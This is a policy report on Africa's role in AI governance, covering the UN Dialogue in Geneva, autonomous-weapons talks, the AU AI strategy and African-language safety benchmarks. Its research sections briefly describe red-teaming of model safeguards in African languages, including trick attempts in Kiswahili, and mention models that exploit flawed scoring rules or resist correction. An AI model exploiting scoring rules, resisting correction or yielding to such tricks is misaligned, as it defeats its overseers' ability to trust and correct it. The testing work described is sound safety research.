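The panel's African members include Rita Orji of Nigeria, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso. Several of them work at universities in Europe or North America. The members don't take instructions from their governments, so they shouldn't be counted as African votes, but they can affect which questions the panel asks and which evidence it takes seriously.

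The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. *AI Explained* (2026), a UN summary reprinted by allAfrica, says the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The panel listed loss of control among the main risks, along with cyberattacks, disinformation and the sexual abuse of women and children. It found more than 40 sets of AI rules and guidelines worldwide, but very little testing of whether they work. Developers do many of the safety assessments of their own models.

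In an interview before the Dialogue, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users (allAfrica, *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, 2026).

Two of the findings matter especially to African governments. The first is that developing countries often depend on models they can't inspect or audit. The second is that the panel had too little evidence from the global South, as its Chinese member Song Haitao told the Dialogue, so it knows less about how AI affects the places with the fewest defences. The panel plans its first full report for 2027.

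For a ministry with no AI specialists, this is free expert advice that doesn't come from a company or a foreign government.

### What African governments said in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Most speakers had three minutes before the organisers cut off the microphone.

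According to the UN's automatic transcripts, *Setting the Scene* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, twenty African representatives spoke in the government sessions. Mohamed Menfi, who heads Libya's Presidential Council, said he was speaking "through a unified African position". He asked for an effective role in designing the rules, infrastructure that African countries can afford, and a share of the benefits when others use African data. Lesotho and Uganda also endorsed a statement by the African Group.

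Behind these shared themes, the governments wanted rather different things:

- Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said voluntary principles were "not enough" and asked for rules that outsiders can audit and that work across borders.
- Algeria wanted a "just, responsible global agreement", and Mali wanted international rules that protect each country's right to control its data.
- Rwanda stressed harmonising rules within Africa, so that companies don't face a different rulebook in every market.
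- Kenya asked for common baselines on safety but not identical laws.
- Malawi's minister complained that countries without reliable electricity must meet the same standards as everyone else, and so must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind".

None of the twenty mentioned biological weapons, and none asked for independent tests of frontier models before release. Dlamini came closest to discussing loss of control when he said AI systems should not be "permitted to determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of states interested in capacity-building, asked countries to share risk assessment tools and safety test data. Sharing these would be useful, but the request was one sentence in a speech mostly about development.

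The government sessions were titled "Harnessing the Benefits of AI for All", which gave speakers a reason to talk about benefits. Safety was one of the Dialogue's four themes and had its own session. But under the same title and time limit, Spain's minister still warned of cyber and biological risks, and the EU's representative talked about what frontier models had become able to do in the previous few weeks.

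Malawi has frequent power cuts, so its minister would understandably use three minutes to ask for electricity and computers. But nobody else will raise the severe risks on Malawi's behalf, and a cyberattack using a frontier model could hit its banks just as hard.

### What got into the summary

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard, but governments didn't negotiate a text. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw governments converging: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

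One African argument clearly made it into the summary. Lesotho's deputy prime minister had said that the main challenge for small states was "not simply access to AI technologies, but the capacity to participate meaningfully". Uruguay, speaking for the G77, a bloc of developing countries that includes most of Africa, said much the same. The co-chairs wrote that AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone". Costa Rica and Iceland had made similar points, so African states deserve only part of the credit for the phrase.

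The demand for a global AI fund did less well. Here is what happened to it:

- In 2024 the UN's advisory body recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and skills. Governments then adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, which asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took this recommendation into account.
- In April 2025, at a summit in Kigali, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration that included a 60-billion-dollar African AI fund.
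- Later that year UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report on financing from the United Nations, and announced consultations on a fund, according to a speech published by the United Nations. In February 2026 he put the target at 3 billion dollars, as Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* records.
- Before the Geneva meeting, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, which has an African focus, asked for a fund for computing power, particularly in fragile states.
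- In Geneva, Zimbabwe strongly supported a global fund. Namibia suggested "maybe even" one. But the G77 went back to the compact's phrase about voluntary financing options.
- The co-chairs' areas of convergence include "sustained investment" but no fund.

The demand had already weakened before the co-chairs started writing, because the developing countries' own joint statement didn't insist on it. Large blocs often have this problem, since a statement that about 130 governments can all accept will usually be vaguer than the one Zimbabwe would have written.

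The fund is still under consideration. Guterres told the Dialogue that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for it, and African states have more than a quarter of the votes there. They could probably help vote to create a fund, but they couldn't make anyone pay into it.

The biggest omission from the four areas of convergence concerns safety. Guterres had put safety first among his four priorities and called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, but the areas of convergence include neither. The United States had told the meeting that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. If African governments had also asked for baselines, the co-chairs would have found it harder to leave them out, although the United States could still have ignored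 the baselines.

### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest current test of what African votes can do about dangerous AI. These weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2013, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The new Dialogue doesn't cover military AI.

African countries have already seen early versions of the technology. Forces allied with the government in Tripoli used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020. Tombe and Kilungu describe this as one of the first documented uses of an autonomous weapon in Africa. That may overstate it, because UN investigators described what the drone could do but didn't establish that it had chosen its targets by itself. Ethiopia and Mali have used the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which has a human operator, and both sides in Sudan's war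 use drones against each other and civilians.

Many African governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Egypt, Ghana, Algeria and Zimbabwe were among the first states to call for a ban. In April 2024, West African governments met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, and called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution about these weapons, in November 2023, 164 states supported it and five opposed it. The opponents included Mali and Niger, whose military governments had moved close to Russia, which also voted against it. A year later, 166 states voted for a stronger resolution in the full Assembly.

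On 21 November 2026 the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, November 2026). The governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

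African states got a start to negotiations and a faster timetable than Washington wanted, but not the treaty commitment many of them had asked for. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because Austria led the General Assembly resolutions and campaign groups had pushed for a treaty for more than a decade. But African votes made up a large part of the majorities, which probably made it more embarrassing for a few governments to keep blocking everything.

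African governments could have had more influence in the Geneva talks. About half of them, including Egypt and Nigeria, have never ratified the underlying treaty, so they can speak but have no formal part in the decisions. Tombe and Kilungu recommend that the AU take part in the UN discussions, and report that African policymakers take the issue seriously but mostly debate it in private. Some governments may also be reluctant to restrict weapons they are buying.

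If the talks fail, a majority could negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly without the United States or Russia. African states helped negotiate the 2017 nuclear ban this way, but the nuclear-armed states stayed out.

It took thirteen years to agree to begin. Frontier AI changes far too quickly for that to be an encouraging precedent.

### Talks without African governments

The United States and China have started to discuss AI directly. After President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Axios*. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans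 must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

These talks are vague and could easily come to nothing. But the two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the frontier developers and about 90 percent of the leading computing power, so an agreement between them could do more about severe risks than any UN summary. A rule that stopped developers in both countries from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons would also protect African countries, including Zambia, even though they had no part in writing it.

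The danger for African states is that the United States and China could also agree to keep powerful models away from everyone else, on the grounds that this is safest. The United States has already cut off foreign access to one model on its own. When it restored access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it settled the terms with the company, without involving the foreign governments whose citizens had lost access. African governments currently have no say in such decisions, though they have strong reasons to want one.

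Ninsiima (2026), in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, sees a larger role for Africa, describing it as an emerging actor in the geopolitics of AI and no longer just a spectator. China is now Africa's largest bilateral creditor, and African minerals, digital infrastructure and markets all matter to its AI plans. African countries do matter commercially to both powers, but this has not yet led either to offer them a place in the talks.

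### Do the powerful need African votes?

The best argument for the UN is that it includes everyone. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told the Dialogue that its "unparalleled comparative advantage" was "the legitimacy of its universality". On this view, rules for a technology that crosses borders will work only if most countries accept them, so even powerful governments must eventually seek the UN's support.

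China seems to think African votes have some influence. At Geneva its minister called the UN the primary channel for governing AI, and promised to use the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building to help developing countries. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for that group, urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, which sounds much like China's complaint about American controls on chips. If China wants African governments to support such language, those governments can ask for something in return. So far they have mostly asked for training, open models and infrastructure. They could also ask Chinese developers to publish their safety tests, but that would mean making demands on a major creditor.

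Votes are less likely to sway the United States. It voted against the panel's members and lost, with no visible effect on its policy. It prefers to deal with its own companies and with individual partner countries. In 1995 the nuclear powers needed votes by a fixed date to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no AI agreement is about to expire, so the United States can wait.

Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, is more hopeful about what the AU can do. The article builds on legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three digital empires: an American one led by companies, a Chinese one led by the state, and a European one that relies on regulation. Spiniello accepts that their rules spread through material ties, such as the value of the EU's market or the cost of leaving an American cloud service, but argues that studying only these three centres makes everyone else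 look like a mere recipient. The AU can have influence without becoming a fourth empire. Through its AI strategy and its agreements on data, cybersecurity and free expression, it can define shared priorities and coordinate positions before international negotiations reach their final stages.

The crop talks support this, since the African Group's early draft helped to secure the rule on advance consent. But importing countries could enforce that rule at their own borders, whereas AI developers remain under other countries' jurisdiction. Early wording on AI can still shape what the UN studies and what its members come to regard as normal. Spiniello asks how the AU can exercise influence when control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated. Good drafting could weaken that control over agendas and concepts, but it won't do much about infrastructure.

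I think the sceptics are right that African votes don't currently affect the decisions that matter most for frontier models, which are being made in Washington, in Beijing and inside a few companies. That could change if the United States and China agree on rules and want other countries to follow them, for example by refusing to host developers who are trying to escape them. They would then need cooperation from governments like Kenya's and South Africa's, which would be in a much better position if they already knew what they wanted.

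The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's next report should be ready by then. The African Group could use the meeting to ask for something specific on safety, such as access to developers' test results for every government whose citizens use the models. The AU would have to give its negotiators clear instructions, and African governments would have to be willing to use some of their three minutes on the request.

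## What can African researchers learn about frontier AI that others miss?

African researchers can find failures in frontier models that developers' own tests miss, especially in African languages and in places with weak public services. Most experiments so far concern language. They show that many models' safeguards work less well in African languages than in English, though the gap is small for the best model in the most recent test. Most tests of how a frontier model could contribute to a disaster in an African country have only been proposed. A few small groups do this work, largely with foreign money, and developers are free to ignore what they find.

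### From test to release

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Capability tests measure what a model can do, for example whether it can deceive people. Propensity tests look at what it does when it has a choice. Control tests check whether safety measures still hold when the model tries to get round them. The results help a developer decide whether to release a model, who can use it and for what. Governments rely on them too. New York requires a frontier developer to describe in detail how it tests for critical harm before it deploys a model, and California requires developers to publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

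A test designed in one place can miss harm in another. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) points out that evaluations often look at a model's answers and leave out the people and equipment around it. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the WHO says universal care requires. A model's wrong suggestion is more dangerous when a tired nurse working alone reads it than when a senior doctor does.

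Ireri and colleagues compare this to WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same methods everywhere and succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. They explain the difference by splitting a risk into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, here malaria. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, such as poor health services. The exposure is how far the hazard can reach people through that weakness. The example is a little too neat, because Africa's mosquitoes also spread malaria unusually well, so the hazard was worse there too. But it shows why a method that worked in Europe could fail in Africa.

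### What counts as a disaster in a small economy?

Ireri and colleagues call an AI risk severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people over months, or hundreds within weeks. A risk also counts as severe if it could cause losses equal to 5 percent of a country's GDP. They based these numbers on recent African disasters, including the attacks on the Ethiopian town of Axum in November 2020, which killed hundreds of civilians in about a day.

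Their death threshold is close to the developers' own, but their economic threshold, 5 percent of GDP, is very different. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both refer to damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For a country with a GDP of 15 billion dollars, roughly the size of Rwanda's, the 5 percent threshold is 750 million dollars. Losses of 200 billion dollars would be about 267 times that threshold and more than 13 times the country's annual GDP.

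| Country | GDP | 5 percent of GDP | A $200 billion loss compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 times |
| Country in the example | $15 billion | $750 million | 13 times |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 times |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6 percent |

The developers' figure is therefore close to 5 percent of GDP for an economy the size of Britain's. Kenya has foreign reserves of about 10 billion dollars and could not absorb a 200 billion dollar loss without a long international bailout.

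The case against American state law is weaker. California and New York both set their economic threshold at about one billion dollars, which is 5 percent of a 20-billion-dollar economy. That is stricter for Kenya than the threshold Ireri and colleagues propose. Their death threshold also doesn't change with population, so it is much harder to reach in São Tomé, with about a quarter of a million people, than in Nigeria.

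A developer couldn't realistically test each model against 55 separate thresholds, and capability tests don't produce results in dollars. The lower figure would mainly change which scenarios evaluators consider worth studying. A cyberattack on a small country's only port or main mobile-money service would never cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could easily cost 5 percent of GDP.

### Separating AI disasters from other disasters

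Two further conditions, amplification and suddenness, narrow the definition. Amplification requires that the harm reach the threshold only because of frontier AI. If a militia used a model to write messages inciting ethnic killings, but the killings would have happened on the same scale anyway, they wouldn't count. Suddenness excludes slow harm, such as a thousand deaths spread over a decade, which Ireri and colleagues would treat as a wider effect of AI on society.

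It is hard to prove that AI made a war or epidemic worse, because each has many causes and nobody can rerun it without the AI. The test in California's law is only whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. Ireri and colleagues want to concentrate scarce resources where AI matters most, which is a sensible way to choose what to study first but would be a bad way to assign responsibility afterwards. They also admit that looking for worse versions of old disasters won't reveal completely new ones.

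To find plausible disasters, they recommend threat modelling, which means working out in advance how something could go wrong. They match methods to common African conditions:

- **Little money:** Reference class forecasting predicts from what happened in similar past cases, such as earlier health emergencies or infrastructure failures. It needs only desk research and public data.
- **Few AI specialists:** In structured expert elicitation, AI experts from abroad estimate what models will be able to do, while African health, security and conflict specialists estimate what that would lead to locally. Organisers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.
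- **Few people online:** Scenario planning works through several possible futures. It can trace indirect routes, such as AI-written incitement that reaches villages by radio or text message.
- **Weak government:** System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts map who is supposed to stop an AI system from doing harm, and what happens if the power or internet connection fails.
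- **Armed conflict:** Hybrid threat modelling combines several methods with a close study of local grievances and armed groups.

The paper applies none of these methods to a full case, so it remains unclear which disasters frontier AI is most likely to make worse. The analysis of control failures is probably the most useful, because it leads directly to safer designs. A clinic should want a tool that fails safely in a power cut even if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

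### Is there an African kind of misalignment?

Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa probably couldn't produce its own kind. Developers everywhere adjust their models with the same mathematics, so a model that learns to exploit a flawed scoring rule will do so in Lagos as well as in London. Models used in Africa also have the same basic designs as models elsewhere. African data differs from Western data, but Ireri and colleagues regard both as samples of the same range of human behaviour.

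They think Africa is more likely to expose faults that AI models already have everywhere. A model can behave well on the kinds of input it saw in training and badly on unfamiliar ones, a problem researchers call distributional shift. For many models, a conversation in Hausa or a clinic with patchy records is unfamiliar.

The argument is based on how training works, and the paper reports no experiment. Still, it is persuasive, and it gives African researchers a better case to put to developers. A company has more reason to fix a general fault that Africans noticed first than a fault that affects only Africa, which it could dismiss as a problem in a small market.

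### Do safeguards hold in African languages?

The most recent test of this, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026), covered ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. About half the prompts asked for something harmful. An AI model drafted the prompts around local situations, and native speakers checked them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored how safely ten other models replied, using 2,500 examples for each model. The table gives five of the results, each scored out of 100.

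| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI, open-weight) | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored only about two points lower outside English, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, lost more than half its score. OpenAI made both GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest, and the model that did the scoring. This may have favored Luna, although people also checked a sample of the scores.

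A low score doesn't always mean the model gave dangerous help. Azime and colleagues found many replies that were garbled, incomplete or off the point, so the user got no help even though the model hadn't actually refused. Across sixteen models, *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals fell from 78.1 percent in English to 62.7 percent in African languages, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 percent. Most of the drop in refusals came from replies in which the model seemed to misunderstand the request. Newer models generally did better. As models learn these languages, misunderstanding will protect people less, so developers need to improve refusals at the same time.

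Some companies also use a guardian model, a separate model that checks conversations and flags any that break the rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in this role on 2,307 items in ten African languages, each pairing a conversation with a set of rules. The score falls when a model misses a breach or raises a false alarm. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 98.4 out of 100 in English, but 80.6 when the conversation and rules were both in an African language. The larger of OpenAI's two open safeguard models fell from 95.1 to 52.0, well below the smaller one's 78.3.

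The test began with questions that 155 African professionals, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote for a Google project. AI models turned these questions into rules and conversations, which Google Translate put into African languages. The team discarded translations that scored badly on an automatic check, but set the cut-off by having native speakers review only 20 examples in each of four languages, so bad translations may explain part of the drop.

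Governments have also run a joint test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led exercise from around early 2025 in which Kenya handled the Kiswahili part. It tested two open-weight models that are now old, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Across all the languages, human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm. At least one responded acceptably to only about half the attempts to trick it.

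The Kenyan reviewers noticed replies that gave part of the forbidden instructions before refusing. They also found that the automatic judge had marked a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. Any Kiswahili speaker would have spotted this mistake, but a company that relied on automatic scoring would have kept the wrong result.

These prompts mostly concern ordinary crime, privacy, hate speech and false information, so they reveal little about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a study closer to that danger, in which Darlington Akogo of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI prompted an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances. He concluded that such models have significant potential for misuse, although designing a substance on a computer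 is much easier than making and spreading it.

### Who does this work?

The ILINA Program in Kenya led the work on severe risks together with the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. The university and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the hub on 28 September 2025, as Julius reported in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). The hub, a university laboratory, aims to put African priorities at the centre of the safety debate. Canadian and British public bodies fund it, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), and the Global Center on AI Governance describes the funding as a multi-year grant.

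Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes in August 2025, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Membership gave it a substantive role in the joint test, where its reviewers decided which Kiswahili replies were acceptable. They appear in the test as "Kenya AISI" (AI safety institute), but Segun and colleagues found no dedicated institute anywhere in Africa, so the label probably referred to a small team with a government mandate.

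Few African governments had done much by then. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African states, or 26.8 percent, showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The bar was low, because a state needed only one of three things: a government policy, a government action or work by a non-governmental group. Only Kenya had all three, and the evidence for its policy was a passage in a digital masterplan that called for a future AI plan. The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, so they don't cover the AU's AI strategy or most of the research described here.

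Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

- base AI rules on human rights, with most attention to the people at greatest risk
- create an African AI safety institute
- teach the public about AI and its dangers
- build early-warning systems for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security

The institute and the language tests would produce the most new knowledge about frontier models. Tests in 25 languages could also give African evaluators a shared standard, as Africa CDC's laboratory certificates have begun to do in biology. The early-warning systems need more caution, because software that flags "incendiary" messages could help a government target its critics. Segun and colleagues themselves report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 so it could delete posts.

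#### Does Africa have a safety institute yet?

Research ICT Africa reported in September 2025 that the continent still had no dedicated centre. The Cape Town hub, which opened later that month, came closest to being one, but it is a university project and can't require a company to hand over a model. In April 2026 the South African lawyer Adams was still calling for a national institute in South Africa.

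A continental institute would need steady funding, and the AU would have to decide how the institute fits with its planned AI centre of excellence. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* suggested in 2025 that the Africa AI Council, which emerged from that year's Kigali summit, set up a working group and then a permanent regional task force. That would probably be quicker to arrange than an institute, but running tests would still require staff and computers.

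### Access, money and people

Outside researchers can buy ordinary access to many frontier models, which is enough for most language tests. Deeper tests may need a version with fewer safeguards, which only the developer can provide. According to a 2025 Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, who co-wrote the severe-risk paper, said he met scepticism when he asked for access to models. Even paid access can end suddenly, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

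Computing power is scarce too. Brookings cites a study of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, in which only 1 percent had a graphics processor on site and another 4 percent paid to use one online. The rest relied on ordinary laptops or restricted free services. Ireri and colleagues estimate that hardware for the largest open-weight models costs $40,000 to more than $300,000, even second-hand.

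Paying to query a closed model may be more affordable than they suggest. They say a project that needs 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, could cost 6,000 dollars a month. But at the price they give, 10 dollars per million tokens of output, it would cost 500 dollars a month, or 6,000 dollars a year.

Researchers can save money by using small models for routine sorting and keeping expensive ones for difficult cases. They can also use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, and apply to developers for computing grants. The grants would help, but a group that depends on OpenAI for access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company.

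Skilled people may be harder to find than money. The same person, Stephanie Kasaon, is an author of the severe-risk paper, the joint government test and Segun and colleagues' agenda. The three language datasets have lead authors at universities in Germany, Canada and the United States, although African researchers and native speakers did much of the work. Brookings says that funders of AI in Africa mostly support health, farming and education. It suggests that safety researchers seek some of that money by showing how unsafe models could undermine those projects.

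### Do developers act on the results?

It is hard to show that African test results lead developers to improve their models. Newer models refuse harmful requests in African languages more reliably, but this may be because developers trained them on more text in those languages, without seeing the results. The governments that ran the joint test didn't disclose which model got which score. That may have made cooperation easier, but a ministry choosing between the two models couldn't use the scores, and neither developer had to answer for the worse ones.

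Developers seem to want this kind of information. Google organised the project that collected the 155 professionals' questions, and its charitable arm helped fund AfriGuard. Brookings recommends that African researchers specialise in tests that developers can't easily do themselves, and ask for model access in return. A team that can test a model in twenty African languages has a useful service to offer developers, at least while they lack such a team of their own.

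African researchers can also improve open-weight models on their own. When Azime and colleagues retrained a small model called Tiny Aya Earth on their data, its score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The same training made another model worse at identifying the type of harm. The team also built a small filter that performed about as well as some much larger models. A hospital or phone company could put a similar filter in front of a frontier model to protect its own users, but this would not change the frontier model itself.

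A developer would change its frontier model only if a regulator or a large customer pressed it to, or if it chose to act on its own. Kenya can at least share its findings with the British and European officials in the safety network, who have more influence over developers than it does. African researchers could also, without any developer's permission, offer their results to the UN's scientific panel, which is short of evidence from the global South.

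## How does the African Union's AI strategy compare with that record?

The African Union (AU) adopted an AI strategy in July 2024. It is mainly a plan for using AI to develop African economies, and its safety section contains no demands on the companies that train frontier models. One clause puts the AU Commission in charge of Africa's part in debates on existential risk, but doesn't specify what the Commission should ask for. By 2026 the AU had the expert group the strategy promised, but was still drafting a common position on AI that ministers first raised in 2019. South Africa made much clearer demands of the nuclear powers in 1995, as the African Group is doing in the current talks on pathogens.

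### Fifteen action areas

In 2019 the AU's committee of communications ministers, meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, asked for a working group to study a "common African stance on AI", a training framework and a think tank. In November 2023 the same committee approved an outline for a strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024, and the AU's Executive Council of ministers adopted the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July. According to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the work, with technical support from UNESCO.

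The strategy isn't binding, and it leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy.

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: benefits, risks, capabilities, cooperation and investment. The main text adds governance as a sixth and divides the work into fifteen action areas.

| Part of the strategy | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | Laws and institutions for AI |
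| Benefits | Public services; farming, health, education and other priority sectors; private companies; start-ups |
| Capabilities | Data and computing; skills; research; reliable information and media literacy |
| Risks | Ethics and inclusion; safety and security |
| Investment | Public and private money |
| Cooperation | Within Africa; with other regions; in global AI governance |

The timetable runs to 2030. In the first phase, from 2025 to 2026, the AU is supposed to set up institutions, help governments write national strategies and look for money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028.

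National strategies are the most visible part of this. The AU counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy in mid-2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Several more have followed. Ghana's cabinet approved one in February 2026 and Zimbabwe launched one that March, according to competition law scholar Ugwumba (2026). It is hard to know how many of these governments were responding to the AU, since many countries outside Africa were writing AI strategies too.

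### What the strategy means by safety

The strategy's section on safety defines a safe AI system as one that keeps intruders out, doesn't leak data, and has operators who find and fix any breach quickly. This is a reasonable definition of computer security, but it doesn't cover a model that is dangerous when it works as designed, or one that resists correction.

The section also lists wider threats taken from a British government paper on frontier AI. They include cyberattacks, fraud, images of child abuse, fake media that erode trust in government, and failures in power grids or other infrastructure that depends on AI. The strategy also describes how AI could make a war worse. If one country's system wrongly predicts an attack, that country may raise its defences, its rival may do the same, and each side's software will then treat the other's response as further evidence of an attack.

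The section doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control or tests of a model before its release. It recommends five actions:

- set up an expert group on AI, peace and security
- raise awareness of these issues among member states
- designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security
- strengthen national cybersecurity
- hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security

Stronger cybersecurity would help against attacks that use frontier models as well as against ordinary crime. If a hacker uses a frontier model to attack a Kenyan bank, the bank's own defences will matter regardless of what the developer did to prevent misuse. The other four actions would mostly produce knowledge and meetings, which the continent also needs because it has few AI safety specialists.

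The strategy's most ambitious safety proposal, in the chapter on governance, is for the AU to create an independent ethics board. The board would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems with the potential to impact African societies significantly". The strategy doesn't explain who would have to apply or what would happen to a group that didn't, so although this sounds a little like a licence for frontier models, OpenAI would have no reason to submit its plans, even if a university in Accra might.

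The strategy's summary also ends with requests to four audiences, including the private sector. It asks companies to work with innovators, invest, and support African data, computing, skills and research. It doesn't ask them to test their products or share the results.

### A clause on existential risk

The strategy's section on global governance recommends that the AU Commission "coordinate and lead" African participation in debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Existential risks are those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

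In a strategy shared by 55 governments, the AU made its own secretariat responsible for the most extreme danger from a technology that no African company builds. It did so less than a year after only three African states had signed the Bletchley declaration. A Commission official who wanted to raise loss of control at the UN could cite this clause as authority.

However, none of the eight actions that follow in that section returns to the subject. They are about getting Africans into the room and preparing them:

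- create a high-level mechanism, overseen by the Commission, to coordinate member states
- use the strategy as a basis for taking part in international talks
- train diplomats and officials
- circulate information about major AI events
- hold workshops to agree common positions before those events
- build a web portal listing them
- hold discussions beforehand to gather views
- encourage member states to bid to host such events

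The strategy gives practical reasons for this: most meetings take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, some officials don't hear about the events in time, and African experts often attend on behalf of institutions elsewhere. But it covers only attendance and agreed positions, and doesn't suggest what a position on existential risk might contain. Two years later, when African governments spoke at the UN's Dialogue in Geneva, none of them asked for independent tests of frontier models.

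### Which promises has the AU kept?

| Promise in the strategy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | Exists, as the AU's AI Advisory Group |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | No sign of one; in April 2026 the AU was still exploring a general AI centre |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Unclear; the AU co-hosted a general AI dialogue in May 2025 |
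| High-level coordination mechanism | Unclear |
| Common African positions | The one on AI, peace and security was unfinished in April 2026 |

The strategy schedules the creation of centres of excellence for 2025 and 2026, so the safety centre is probably late. The AU Commission held the May 2025 dialogue in Addis Ababa with Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies, and participants came from more than 40 African countries. According to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), they discussed developing and regulating AI, and called for investment, inclusion and innovation. The dialogue doesn't seem to have been the promised safety conference.

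#### The Peace and Security Council

Most of the visible progress has come from the AU's Peace and Security Council. It held its first session on AI on 13 June 2024, five weeks before ministers adopted the strategy. The theme was AI's "Impact on Peace and Security in Africa" (African Union Peace and Security Council, *Communiqué*, 2024), and the Council asked the Commission for an advisory group that would report every six months.

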